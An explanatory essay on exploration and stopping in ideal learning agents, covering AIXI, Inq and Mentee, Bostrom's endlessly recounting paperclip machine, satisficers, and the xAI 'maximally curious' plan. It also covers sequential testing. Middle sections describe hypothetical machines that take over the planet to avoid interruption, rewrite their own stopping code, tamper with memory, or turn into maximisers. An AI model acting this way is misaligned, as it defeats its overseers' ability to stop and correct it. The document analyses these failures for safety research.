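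The ideal agent starts with a list of every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds that involve chance. Each world is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after any action. The agent assigns every hypothesis a starting probability, called its prior, with higher priors for worlds that shorter programs can simulate. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others.

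In symbols, ν is a hypothesis, h is the history of actions and observations so far, and w(ν | h) is the probability of ν given that history. The agent's prediction for an observation e after an action a is the weighted average

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

When observation e arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). If a hypothesis gave e twice the average probability, its weight doubles.

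The standard universal prior gives each world ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. A world with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI, a purely theoretical reference point that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses this prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that no program can eventually settle on exactly AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answer forever, but a program can settle on choices that are nearly as good.

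### Seeking entropy and seeking information

In 2011, Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no reward from outside and aims only to explore its world. One version seeks entropy, which means that it chooses the actions whose results it expects to be most surprising. It values a plan by the average, under its own predictions, of

−log ξ(observations | history, plan)

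This goal works well in a world without chance. Suppose eight hypotheses are equally probable, each predicts one next observation, and two of them predict a blue light. If the light is blue, six hypotheses are ruled out and the other two each rise in probability from 1/8 to 1/2. The surprise, −ln(2/8), and the information gain are both 1.39 nats.

In a world with chance, the two quantities differ. The expected surprise then splits into noise and ignorance, as the curious agent's reward did, but averaged over all hypotheses:

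expected surprise = Σ_ν w(ν) H(ν) + Σ_ν w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ)

H(ν) is the entropy of the next observation in world ν, and KL(ν ‖ ξ) measures how far ν's predictions are from the agent's average prediction, ξ. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that the second sum equals the expected information gain.

An entropy seeker collects both sums, so a noisy television can trap it as it does curious agents. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that his earlier agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned screen forever. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds that noise traps the agent only if the noise generator is rich enough. For an agent that looks one step ahead, the noise must offer more surprise than anything else within reach. A fair coin offers 0.69 nats per flip, while a room with four equally likely layouts offers 1.39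 nats, so the agent looks into the room first. Once the agent knows all the rooms, the coin still offers 0.69 nats per flip, so the agent goes back to it.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces an information-seeking agent that maximises only the second sum. The agent assigns no value to flipping a coin with known odds, however unpredictable the flips are. The paper also proves that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it learns the consequences of its own behaviour but may never learn those of the alternatives.

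### How much there is to learn

An information seeker can run out of things to learn. The entropy of its prior measures its initial uncertainty about which world it is in:

Ent(w) = Σ_ν w(ν) ln(1/w(ν))

Leike measures the information gain from an observation as the fall in this entropy. If w₀ is the prior and w_t the agent's beliefs after t observations, the gains over T observations add up to

[Ent(w₀) − Ent(w₁)] + [Ent(w₁) − Ent(w₂)] + … + [Ent(w_{T−1}) − Ent(w_T)] = Ent(w₀) − Ent(w_T)

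All the intermediate terms cancel. Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed Ent(w₀), the entropy of the prior.

Information gain measured this way can be negative for a single observation. If an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and a result lowers its confidence to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Under the measure introduced earlier, which tracks how far beliefs move, the same result is a gain of 0.51 nats. The two measures have the same average over possible results, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, so the bound on total expected gain holds for both.

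Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, with each hypothesis equally likely at first. The prior's entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is all the agent can expect to learn about which coin it has. The first flip has an expected surprise of 0.61 nats, of which 0.51 is noise and only 0.10 is information. If the coin is fair and the first 20 flips include 10 heads, the fair hypothesis is then about 27,000 times as probable as the other. The agent's remaining uncertainty is about 0.0004 nats, so the information seeker has almost nothing left to gain. The entropy seeker still expects 0.69 nats of surprise from every further flip. After 1,000 flips it has collected about 690 nats, even though there were only 0.69 nats to learn.

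The bound can also be derived one world at a time. The agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it. The total distance between the predictions of ν and those of the agent is therefore at most ln(1/w(ν)). Averaging this limit over the prior gives the prior's entropy again. Under the universal prior, the limit is K(ν) bits, so the agent can learn at most K bits in a world that takes K bits to describe.

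### Which priors have finite entropy

The bound is useful only if the prior has finite entropy, which it may not when there are infinitely many hypotheses. In the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias, the nth flip yields about 1/(2n) nats. These gains add up without limit, although the first million flips yield only about 7 nats in total. Leike notes that the expected information gain over unlimited time may have no finite total unless the prior has finite entropy or the agent discounts the future, giving later gains less weight.

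AIXI's prior, 2^(−K(ν)), fails the condition because its entropy is infinite. The worlds that display a single whole number n forever are enough to show this. A program can specify n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant, so the weight of the nth world is at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²). A small weight w adds w log(1/w) to the entropy, so each of these worlds adds at least a constant times 1/(n log n), and the sum of those terms over all n is infinite. The amount an agent can learn is finite in each world, but its average over all worlds is infinite.

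Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve the problem with a slightly steeper prior. Their weights are proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε above zero, which they state makes the entropy finite. Each world contributes roughly 2^(−K) × K × 2^(−εK) to the entropy. The factor K × 2^(−εK) has a maximum, and the 2^(−K) terms add up to at most 1, so the total is finite. Orseau and colleagues define their information seeker for any prior but concentrate on one based on the universal prior. The entropy bound places no limit on that agent if it uses the plain weights 2^(−K).

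### Why an agent that stops exploring can stay wrong forever

Most agents also have to earn reward, and exploring means giving up reward they could have had from a familiar action. At some point the ideal agent may decide that it would give up too much. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before an unknown switching time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action never switching, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and smaller probabilities to each later switching time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1.

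At the start, trying the risky action once and then returning to the safe one if it fails is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying. Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never switch is now 102/103. One more try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent is better off with the safe action. No later try is worthwhile either. If the risky action switches at step 1,000, the agent will go on collecting 0.5 per step when it could have had 1, and nothing it observes will reveal the mistake.

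Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Leike reports that Orseau proved it affects every agent that maximises expected reward over a list containing all computable worlds. For each such agent, there is a world in which, from some step onwards, the agent's value stays exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value.

A badly chosen prior can keep AIXI following almost any fixed routine. Leike constructs one that assigns a high probability to worlds where any departure from the routine leads to zero reward forever. Following the routine never tests that belief, so AIXI departs only if it expects the routine itself to yield almost no reward.

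### What asymptotic optimality requires

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that rules out staying wrong forever. An agent meets the strong version if, in every computable world,

V*(h_t) − V(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

where V is the expected discounted reward from the agent's current position and V* is the most that any policy could get from there. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

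For example, suppose one button pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent that knows the better button but tests the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 tests in its first million steps. It meets the weak version of the standard in this world because the share of steps spent on tests goes to zero, but it fails the strong version because its value drops at every test. An agent that tests with probability 1/t at step t makes about 14 tests in the first million steps. It also never stops testing, but it meets both versions because the chance of a test at step t goes to zero as t grows.

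In some computable worlds, random tests at that rate are not enough. Suppose the chance to learn something arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected total number of tests at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may never make the discovery.

Random tests are also too short. Leike explains that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, and each time for long enough to cover nearly all the future that matters to it. At a discount of 0.9 per step, 44 steps cover 99% of that future. If the agent explored only finitely often, the world could change after its last attempt. BayesExp, an agent that *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) credits to Tor Lattimore, meets the weak version of the standard. It follows the information seeker's policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise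 maximises reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so no amount of remaining information stays too small to pursue.

### How Inq explores less and less

Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no agent without randomness in its choices can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that an agent with such randomness can. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, considers expeditions, which are plans of m steps that maximise expected information gain. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

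ρ = min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that sets how readily it explores. It also considers expeditions that began up to m − 1 steps ago, so that it has some chance of completing each one. With the remaining probability it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The cap on ρ is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each two-step expedition. The caps for all lengths and starting times add up to exactly 1. Inq draws again at every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition by this route only if it selects that expedition ten times in a row. The cap for each ten-step expedition is 1/1,100, so the chance of this is at most (1/1,100)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this looks inefficient, but an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep losing reward and fail the strong standard.

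The proof uses the entropy bound to show that the probability of exploring goes to zero. If the probability of some expedition exceeded a fixed positive number infinitely often, Inq would complete that expedition infinitely often and gain at least a fixed amount of information each time on average. The total would be infinite, which is impossible with a finite-entropy prior. Since the probability of exploring depends on how much Inq expects to learn, the expected gain goes to zero too. Inq's predictions then become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, so it can choose the best one.

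The theorem requires that Inq does not become more and more far-sighted over time. A constant discount such as 0.9 per step satisfies this.

### Why an optimal learner must try everything

An agent that never stops exploring eventually tries dangerous actions too. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2020 for every asymptotically optimal agent, under one condition. Their No Heaven Assumption is that no sequence of actions in the true world has a value approaching 1, the maximum. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly the maximum at nearly every step that matters to it.

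The first result is a lemma about trying everything. Take any computable plan, any number of steps m and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent follows the plan only a certain number of times, say seven, and then never again.
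2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until someone follows the plan an eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The second world is computable, so the agent must approach optimal behaviour there too.
4. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so its observations are the same in both worlds and so is its behaviour.
5. In the second world the eighth attempt is worth 1. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so the gap never closes.

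The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for seven million attempts, because no number of failures rules out a world in which the next attempt succeeds. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely but could not be sure without jumping.

Theorem 1, which follows from the lemma, states that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. Suppose the agent keeps getting into situations where some plan would destroy it with probability at least 0.001. The lemma implies that the agent will try such a plan again and again. Its chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most 0.005%. With unlimited attempts, the chance falls to zero.

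Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as incapacitated if its destruction stops being possible. They argue that a person or an autopilot that can no longer cause its own destruction has lost much of its normal ability to act. The formal condition is broader than this interpretation, since it would also cover an agent whose surroundings became completely safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that an event could become inaccessible without the agent being truly incapacitated. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so the agent will make any discovery that stays within its reach.

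The result is almost the same for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, which must keep repeating every plan in situations that make up a lasting share of its time but may neglect situations that become increasingly rare. Dropping the No Heaven Assumption makes little difference in practice, because Inq, BayesExp and a third agent, based on Thompson sampling, try everything even when the assumption is false. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

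### Settling for less than optimality

One solution is to require good behaviour in fewer worlds. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Under this assumption, in worlds with finitely many fully visible states, some algorithms have a limit on how many steps they perform noticeably worse than the best policy, which holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Leike thinks such limits are probably impossible for a list as large as all computable worlds.

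Cohen and colleagues object that assuming mistakes are recoverable doesn't remove the danger of exploring in the real world. They compare safe exploration to raising a child. Parents arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to avoid fatal experiments. On this view, a designer has to provide surroundings in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

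The ideal agent could instead stop exploring when its expected reward favours stopping, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable in light of their theorem. But the agent then depends on its prior, and a bad prior can keep AIXI stuck in a routine.

### Exploration guided by a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, called Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its actions when it explores. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that is safe but not especially good at the task.

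Mentee starts with a list of possible worlds and a list of possible mentor policies, with a finite-entropy prior over each. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. One theorem shows that the probability of handing over goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount of information to gain about the world and the mentor together. A second theorem shows that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee's predictions become more accurate over time, so if the mentor's behaviour would earn more, Mentee would notice and switch to it. Both theorems require the true mentor policy to be on the list and, as with Inq, a horizon that doesn't keep growing.

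Theorem 1 doesn't apply to Mentee because Mentee isn't asymptotically optimal. If the mentor never opens a certain door, Mentee may never discover what is behind it.

The researchers tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

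Orseau and colleagues report that their information seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and both Inq and BayesExp explore by seeking information. But an agent can avoid a trap only if it already suspects one, and in the grid the agent could not know which cells were dangerous before entering them. Mentee got that knowledge from its mentor. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it may still reach a trap by generalising badly while it pursues reward.

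### What unlimited time implies for finite runs

These theorems all concern unlimited time, but real runs end. Asymptotic optimality does not constrain any finite period, so an agent could do nothing for a million steps, behave like Inq afterwards and still meet the standard. Theorem 1 likewise gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, and Leike does not try to give rates of convergence. The constants in the proofs can also be enormous. For example, the bound on Mentee's exploration divides the prior's entropy by the prior weight of the true world. For a world with a 100-bit program and a weight near 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that multiplies the entropy by about 10³⁰.

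The grid experiment shows that the danger can arrive early, but one cell in five was deadly, so we can infer little from it about how soon an agent would meet a rarer hazard.

In a finite run, a designer can give up asymptotic optimality and keep the entropy bound. Suppose an agent like BayesExp explores only when it expects to gain more than 0.01 nats, and this threshold never falls. Its total expected gain cannot exceed the prior's entropy, so the average number of explorations is at most that entropy divided by 0.01. For the coin with two hypotheses, this is 0.69/0.01, or about 69 flips. That average is over both hypotheses. If the coin is fair, the guaranteed limit doubles to about 139, because the prior weight of the truth was 1/2. If an unexpected result later makes the agent unsure again, the expected gain can rise above the threshold and exploration resumes. The agent with the safe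 and risky actions would see no such unexpected result, because the safe action keeps giving a reward of 0.5 after the risky one has switched.

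## Machines that want certainty, and machines that want knowledge for its own sake

An agent with a small, clearly limited task may still investigate forever if its goal makes even a tiny remaining doubt worth removing. The standard example comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Programmers tell such a machine to make exactly one million paperclips, expecting it to then stop. It makes the paperclips but keeps recounting them, because it can never be completely sure the number is right.

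For anyone who wanted the paperclips, this investigation converged after the first few counts, but it never converges by the machine's own goal because each recount still makes success slightly more likely. The machine compares the value of the next count with what it would lose by counting, as a sensible agent should, but it loses nothing. It doesn't overestimate what it will find, and it gets no reward for looking.

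### Why the machine never stops counting

The argument has three main premises. First, the machine maximises expected utility, meaning it chooses the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. Second, it loses nothing by continuing. Third, it has no other goal that could use the same time and materials.

Bostrom adds that a reasonable machine "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed. Its sensors or memory might be faulty, and each piece of evidence changes the odds only by a finite factor. Suppose the machine is 1,000 times as likely to count one million items if there really are one million as if there are not. Three independent counts of one million would then turn even odds into a billion to one, but no finite number of counts would make the machine certain.

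To put numbers on the value of checking, suppose that success is worth 1 and that an unchecked batch is certain to contain a mistake. Each check includes repairing whatever it finds, and halves the chance that a mistake remains. The nth check is then worth

(1/2)^(n−1) − (1/2)^n = (1/2)^n

The 20th check is worth about a millionth and the 40th about a trillionth. Both are still better than doing nothing, so a machine that pays nothing for checks never stops. If each check costs 0.001, it stops after nine:

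| Check | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Value of the check | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0.03025 |
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.00195 | 0.00095 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | −0.00002 |

A chance of failure keeps the machine going only if some action can reduce that chance. The example assumes that counting again always reduces it and never does harm. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the batch beyond repair, the machine would stop after 19 checks, even if checking had no other downside. A very capable machine might respond by inventing safer checks. According to John Danaher's commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom imagines the machine building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. Bostrom calls this kind of runaway construction "infrastructure profusion".

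The first premise of Bostrom's argument is that a machine chooses its actions by their effect on its chance of success. Ordinary software doesn't, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A script that finds the prime factors of a number, for example, prints its answer and exits, and it checks the answer only if the programmer included a check.

### Costs, deadlines and competing goals

Penalizing each action removes the assumption that the machine loses nothing by continuing. This works well when the value of each further check shrinks quickly. In the halving example, cutting the penalty from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds only ten checks, for a total of 19. But the problem returns if the penalties shrink as fast as the value of the checks. Suppose the first check carries a penalty of 0.1 and each later penalty is half the previous one, because the machine keeps improving its equipment. Every check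 is then worth five times its penalty, so the machine never stops, although its penalties total less than 0.2.

The penalty also has to cover the harm people care about. A penalty on electricity use would not discourage the machine from seizing a factory. Bostrom accepts that a machine might stop if its goal penalised strategies with excessively wide effects on the world. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), reading-group notes on his book, participants suggest limits on energy, computing time and the area the machine may touch. One commenter warns that a machine whose goal is to make ten paperclips and shut down, with no penalty for delay, might first take over the planet so that nobody could interrupt it.

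Competing goals give a machine better uses for its resources than re-checking a finished task. They are one reason people rarely check a locked door twenty times. But they help only while at least one of them still needs those resources. If a machine has three goals and has apparently achieved them all, it may go on re-checking all three results.

A deadline works differently, by making later checks worthless. If the machine must make its paperclips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. "As soon as possible" doesn't have this effect. A machine told to fetch milk as soon as possible will hurry to the shop, but it can spend forever confirming the delivery afterwards, because that doesn't make the milk any later. Even a fixed deadline doesn't fully solve the problem unless checks also carry at least a small penalty, because the machine can't be certain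 that its clock is right, so there is always some chance that it still has time.

A machine with a repeating goal, such as making ten million paperclips every year, has a reason to avoid drastic checks. After 30 checks of this year's batch, the chance of a mistake is about one in a billion, and another check would lower it by only about one in two billion. Taking over more equipment to run that check could cause an accident or provoke people to resist, and either might ruin next year's production. The machine can still run harmless checks.

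### Stopping at 95% certainty

A designer could instead tell the machine to stop once it is 95% sure. The premise that the machine maximises then no longer holds, because it doesn't try to get from 95% to 99%. In the halving example, it stops after five checks, when it is 96.9% sure, even if more checks would use no resources.

A machine can stop when it is 95% sure of its paperclips without first confirming that it is 95% sure. The program compares a stored number with 0.95 and exits when the number is higher, much as a thermostat turns off the heating without verifying its own reading. If the machine had to be certain of its confidence too, it might check that confidence, then its confidence in the check, and so on, because it can't be certain of either.

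The regress can return if the designer makes the threshold part of the goal, so that the machine values being 95% sure. The machine then has a reason to examine its own confidence, and perhaps to raise it by tampering with its memory. If the threshold is instead a line of code outside the goal that ends the run, a machine that can rewrite its own code may delete that line, because stopping at 95% lowers its expected success.

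A threshold may also be unreachable. If there is a 6% chance that the machine's camera misreads paperclips and no available test can rule this out, the machine's confidence never gets past 94%, and it never stops if its threshold is higher. A machine that weighed the benefit of each check against the time and resources it used would stop when its checks no longer helped.

Bostrom himself objects that the machine might reach 95% by a method no human would choose. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this reply, because it is hard to say how seriously to take outlandish possibilities about advanced AI. The objection is a reason not to treat a threshold as a guarantee of safety. But it doesn't show that the machine would keep re-checking, since a machine that reaches 95% by a strange method still stops there.

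### Satisficing, milder optimisation and boredom

Satisficing, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a machine whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has reached its target and can stop.

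Whether this removes the re-checking depends on where the limit appears in the formula. Armstrong's machine stops when

E[number of paperclips] ≥ 9

where E means the expected value. A similar-looking design maximises

E[min(number of paperclips, 9)]

This value stays below 9 as long as there is any chance that the machine has made fewer than nine. The second machine is still a maximiser, so it goes on checking just as Bostrom's does. The first machine stops, but it would settle for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten.

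Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficer able to modify itself may not remain one. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, so becoming a maximiser can be an easy way to reach the target. A commenter gives a case where it is the only way. A game-show contestant wants an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, but becoming a maximiser would raise this to 9 because she would wait for the ten.

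Other commenters point out that a satisficer already at its target has no incentive to change. It has no incentive to avoid changing either, so its behaviour depends on how it chooses between acceptable options. A designer could make it prefer doing nothing. Armstrong notes in the discussion that forbidding the machine from ever letting its expected utility fall below the target again backfires, because it can blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving bad news.

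*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a milder form of optimisation, in which an agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is as much a miss as falling short. This removes maximisation from the premises, but the expected value can match the target even when the actual result does not. If the target is one million paperclips, a machine that is equally likely to have made 999,999 or 1,000,001 has met it in expectation and could stop, even though it has certainly not made exactly one million.

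Some participants in these debates propose boredom as a cure. A dislike of repetition would be a competing goal that discourages the machine from recounting the same paperclips. But the machine could still find endless new things to do, such as weighing the paperclips, photographing them and investigating the accuracy of its scales. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book on superintelligence, argues that a mind without a dislike of boredom would not adopt one. A designer would therefore have to build it in and make sure that the machine kept it.

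### Information for a purpose and knowledge as an end

An agent that seeks information for a purpose should stop when more information is worth less than the resources needed to get it. Bostrom's machine also seeks information for a purpose, and keeps going only because it loses nothing by continuing. For an agent that values knowledge for its own sake, finishing a task doesn't make further knowledge worthless. The ideal information-seeking agents can run out of things to learn, but only when little uncertainty remains about their whole world.

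As an extreme example of exploration with a purpose, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, counting tastier cheesecake for more, and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to test every plausible recipe, never trying the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again, because material used for tests can't become more of that cheesecake. A machine that valued discovering recipes for its own sake would have no reason to make this switch.

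### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

In 2023 Elon Musk said that his new company, xAI, might make a superintelligent machine safe by building it to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He argued that a machine trying to understand the universe would have a reason to preserve humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The argument is strongest with the added point that a machine cannot go back and study a civilisation it has destroyed.

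The plan also avoids the question of whose morality to program. Musk worried that teaching a machine what is good also teaches it what the opposite would be, so that a small disturbance could reverse its behaviour. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander sympathises with part of the plan because he thinks giving an AI exactly today's values could permanently prevent moral progress.

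Alexander nevertheless argues that the plan would be dangerous if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he notes, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious machine might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also need fewer resources to learn from simulated people than from real ones.

A curious machine could also lose interest in people. Like a game-playing agent rewarded for learning progress, it would turn to something else once it had learned how human happiness works. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Musk's comparison with Mars shows at most that people are more interesting than an empty planet. For the plan to work, people would have to remain more interesting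 than anything else the machine could do with the same matter.

Alexander also doubts that developers could reliably create the curiosity Musk has in mind. Training can reward behaviour that looks curious, such as exploring ruins in Guatemala or the moons of Neptune, but many goals would produce that behaviour. One possible result is a machine that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system, because it could be completely sure about an empty one. Such a machine would want knowledge, but it would also demand certainty, as Bostrom's machine does when it keeps counting.

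Another machine might judge how interesting something is by its complexity, and so prefer random noise to people. The noisy television problem is a small-scale precedent. The fixes for it make noise less attractive, but they don't make a machine interested in people.

An AI that follows orders would be easier to stop. If Musk ordered it to be curious and it began to dissect people, he could tell it to stop, but he would lose that control if he made curiosity the AI's own goal. Alexander also sees little evidence for the reversal that Musk fears, and points out that curiosity could flip into a preference for boring things just as easily. He admits that his scenarios are "a bit overdramatic". They are thought experiments about how the plan could fail, and they don't include a probability for any of the failures.

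### Whether a capable machine needs curiosity

Another argument for curiosity is that machines may need it to become capable at all. Knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil just to see what is there may find treasure that no estimate of the benefits would have included. Experimental evidence also comes from the VizDoom maze, where a learner reached a distant goal only with a curiosity reward.

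Soares's *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* accepts that a learner sometimes has to behave as curiosity makes people behave, but argues that it doesn't have to value curiosity as an end. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* applies this to the patch of soil. A machine could notice that strange things have sometimes proved valuable for reasons that weren't obvious, and make a policy of examining them. It might always investigate an odd squawk in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as it learned which investigations proved useful.

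Yudkowsky and Soares compare a built-in love of discovery to a drug that makes people enjoy opening car doors. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and it might leave them opening and closing the door without getting in. A curious agent's loop would be similar, repeating a useful action without achieving its purpose.

Their alternative requires a model of the world good enough to estimate which investigations are likely to be useful, and an untrained learner doesn't have one. An intrinsic reward can get the learner to start exploring, and may become unnecessary once it can plan its own investigations. The maze is therefore good evidence that curiosity helps during training, but weak evidence that a superintelligent machine would need it.

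A commenter on Soares's post argues that curiosity emerges only in certain combinations of agents and environments. The environment must contain enough novelty that evolution can't supply the right behaviour in advance, but not so much that learning becomes useless. The agent must also be able to use what it learns, which is why plants are never curious. On this account, curiosity could emerge through training even if nobody tried to build it in.

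Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also suggest that a machine with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the machine has other goals, because useless investigations take resources away from them. But another of their arguments suggests that a machine whose only final goal is knowledge would keep its curiosity. They imagine a machine that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and refuses to make itself happy because happiness would use resources that could become cubes. A machine that wanted only knowledge would have the same kind of reason to refuse any change that led it to learn less.

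## Statistical experiments that may never stop

An experiment can run forever even if the experimenter accepts occasional mistakes and doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Suppose a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page, and keeps testing until it can say which version earns more per visitor with an error probability of at most δ, say 5%. The paperclip machine reached a similar threshold after five checks because each check halved the remaining doubt. But if the two pages earn the same, more visitors won't reveal a better one, and a test that meets the 5% standard will usually never end.

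### Wald's test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Abraham Wald set out a way to end an experiment as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. In the simplest version for two options, the experimenter knows that one has a mean of 1.0 and the other 0.9, but not which is which. The noise in each observation, here and below, has a standard deviation of 1. The test works as follows:

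1. Draw one result from each option.
2. Calculate how much more likely this pair of results is if the first option is the better one than if the second is.
3. Multiply the running odds by that number.
4. Stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which keeps the error at about 5%.

This takes roughly 550 draws on average. When δ is very small, a test with a fixed number of draws needs about four times as many as Wald's.

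Wald's test also ends if the options are exactly equal. The odds then wander without a trend, but they reach one of the two limits after roughly 900 draws on average, and the resulting choice is arbitrary. The test is certain to end because the experimenter assumed a gap of 0.1 before starting.

### What an unknown gap costs

Usually nobody knows the gap in advance. Finding the best option without that knowledge is called best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines, and statisticians have studied it since the 1950s. An algorithm for it needs rules for choosing what to sample, when to stop and which option to name as the winner. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) introduced Track-and-Stop, which samples the options in the proportions that theory shows to be most efficient.

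No algorithm can avoid a certain minimum of sampling. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove that for two options with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ and a gap of Δ between their means,

E[τ] ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/(2.4δ))

where τ is the total number of draws from both options. The bound applies to any algorithm whose error stays below δ whatever the gap.

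The 8 comes from comparing two cases. In the actual case, the means are 1.0 and 0.9. In the hypothetical case, both means are almost exactly 0.95, but the second option is very slightly better. A reliable algorithm must usually choose the first option in the actual case and the second in the hypothetical one, so it needs enough data to distinguish them. Each option's mean differs by 0.05 between the two cases, so each draw provides 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 nats of evidence on average, which is Δ²/(8σ²). With δ at 5%, the algorithm needs at least ln(1/0.12) = 2.12 nats, or about 2.12/0.00125 ≈ 1,700 draws.

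| Gap | Minimum average number of draws, δ = 5% | Minimum average number of draws, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 170,000 | 298,000 |
| 0.001 | 17 million | 30 million |

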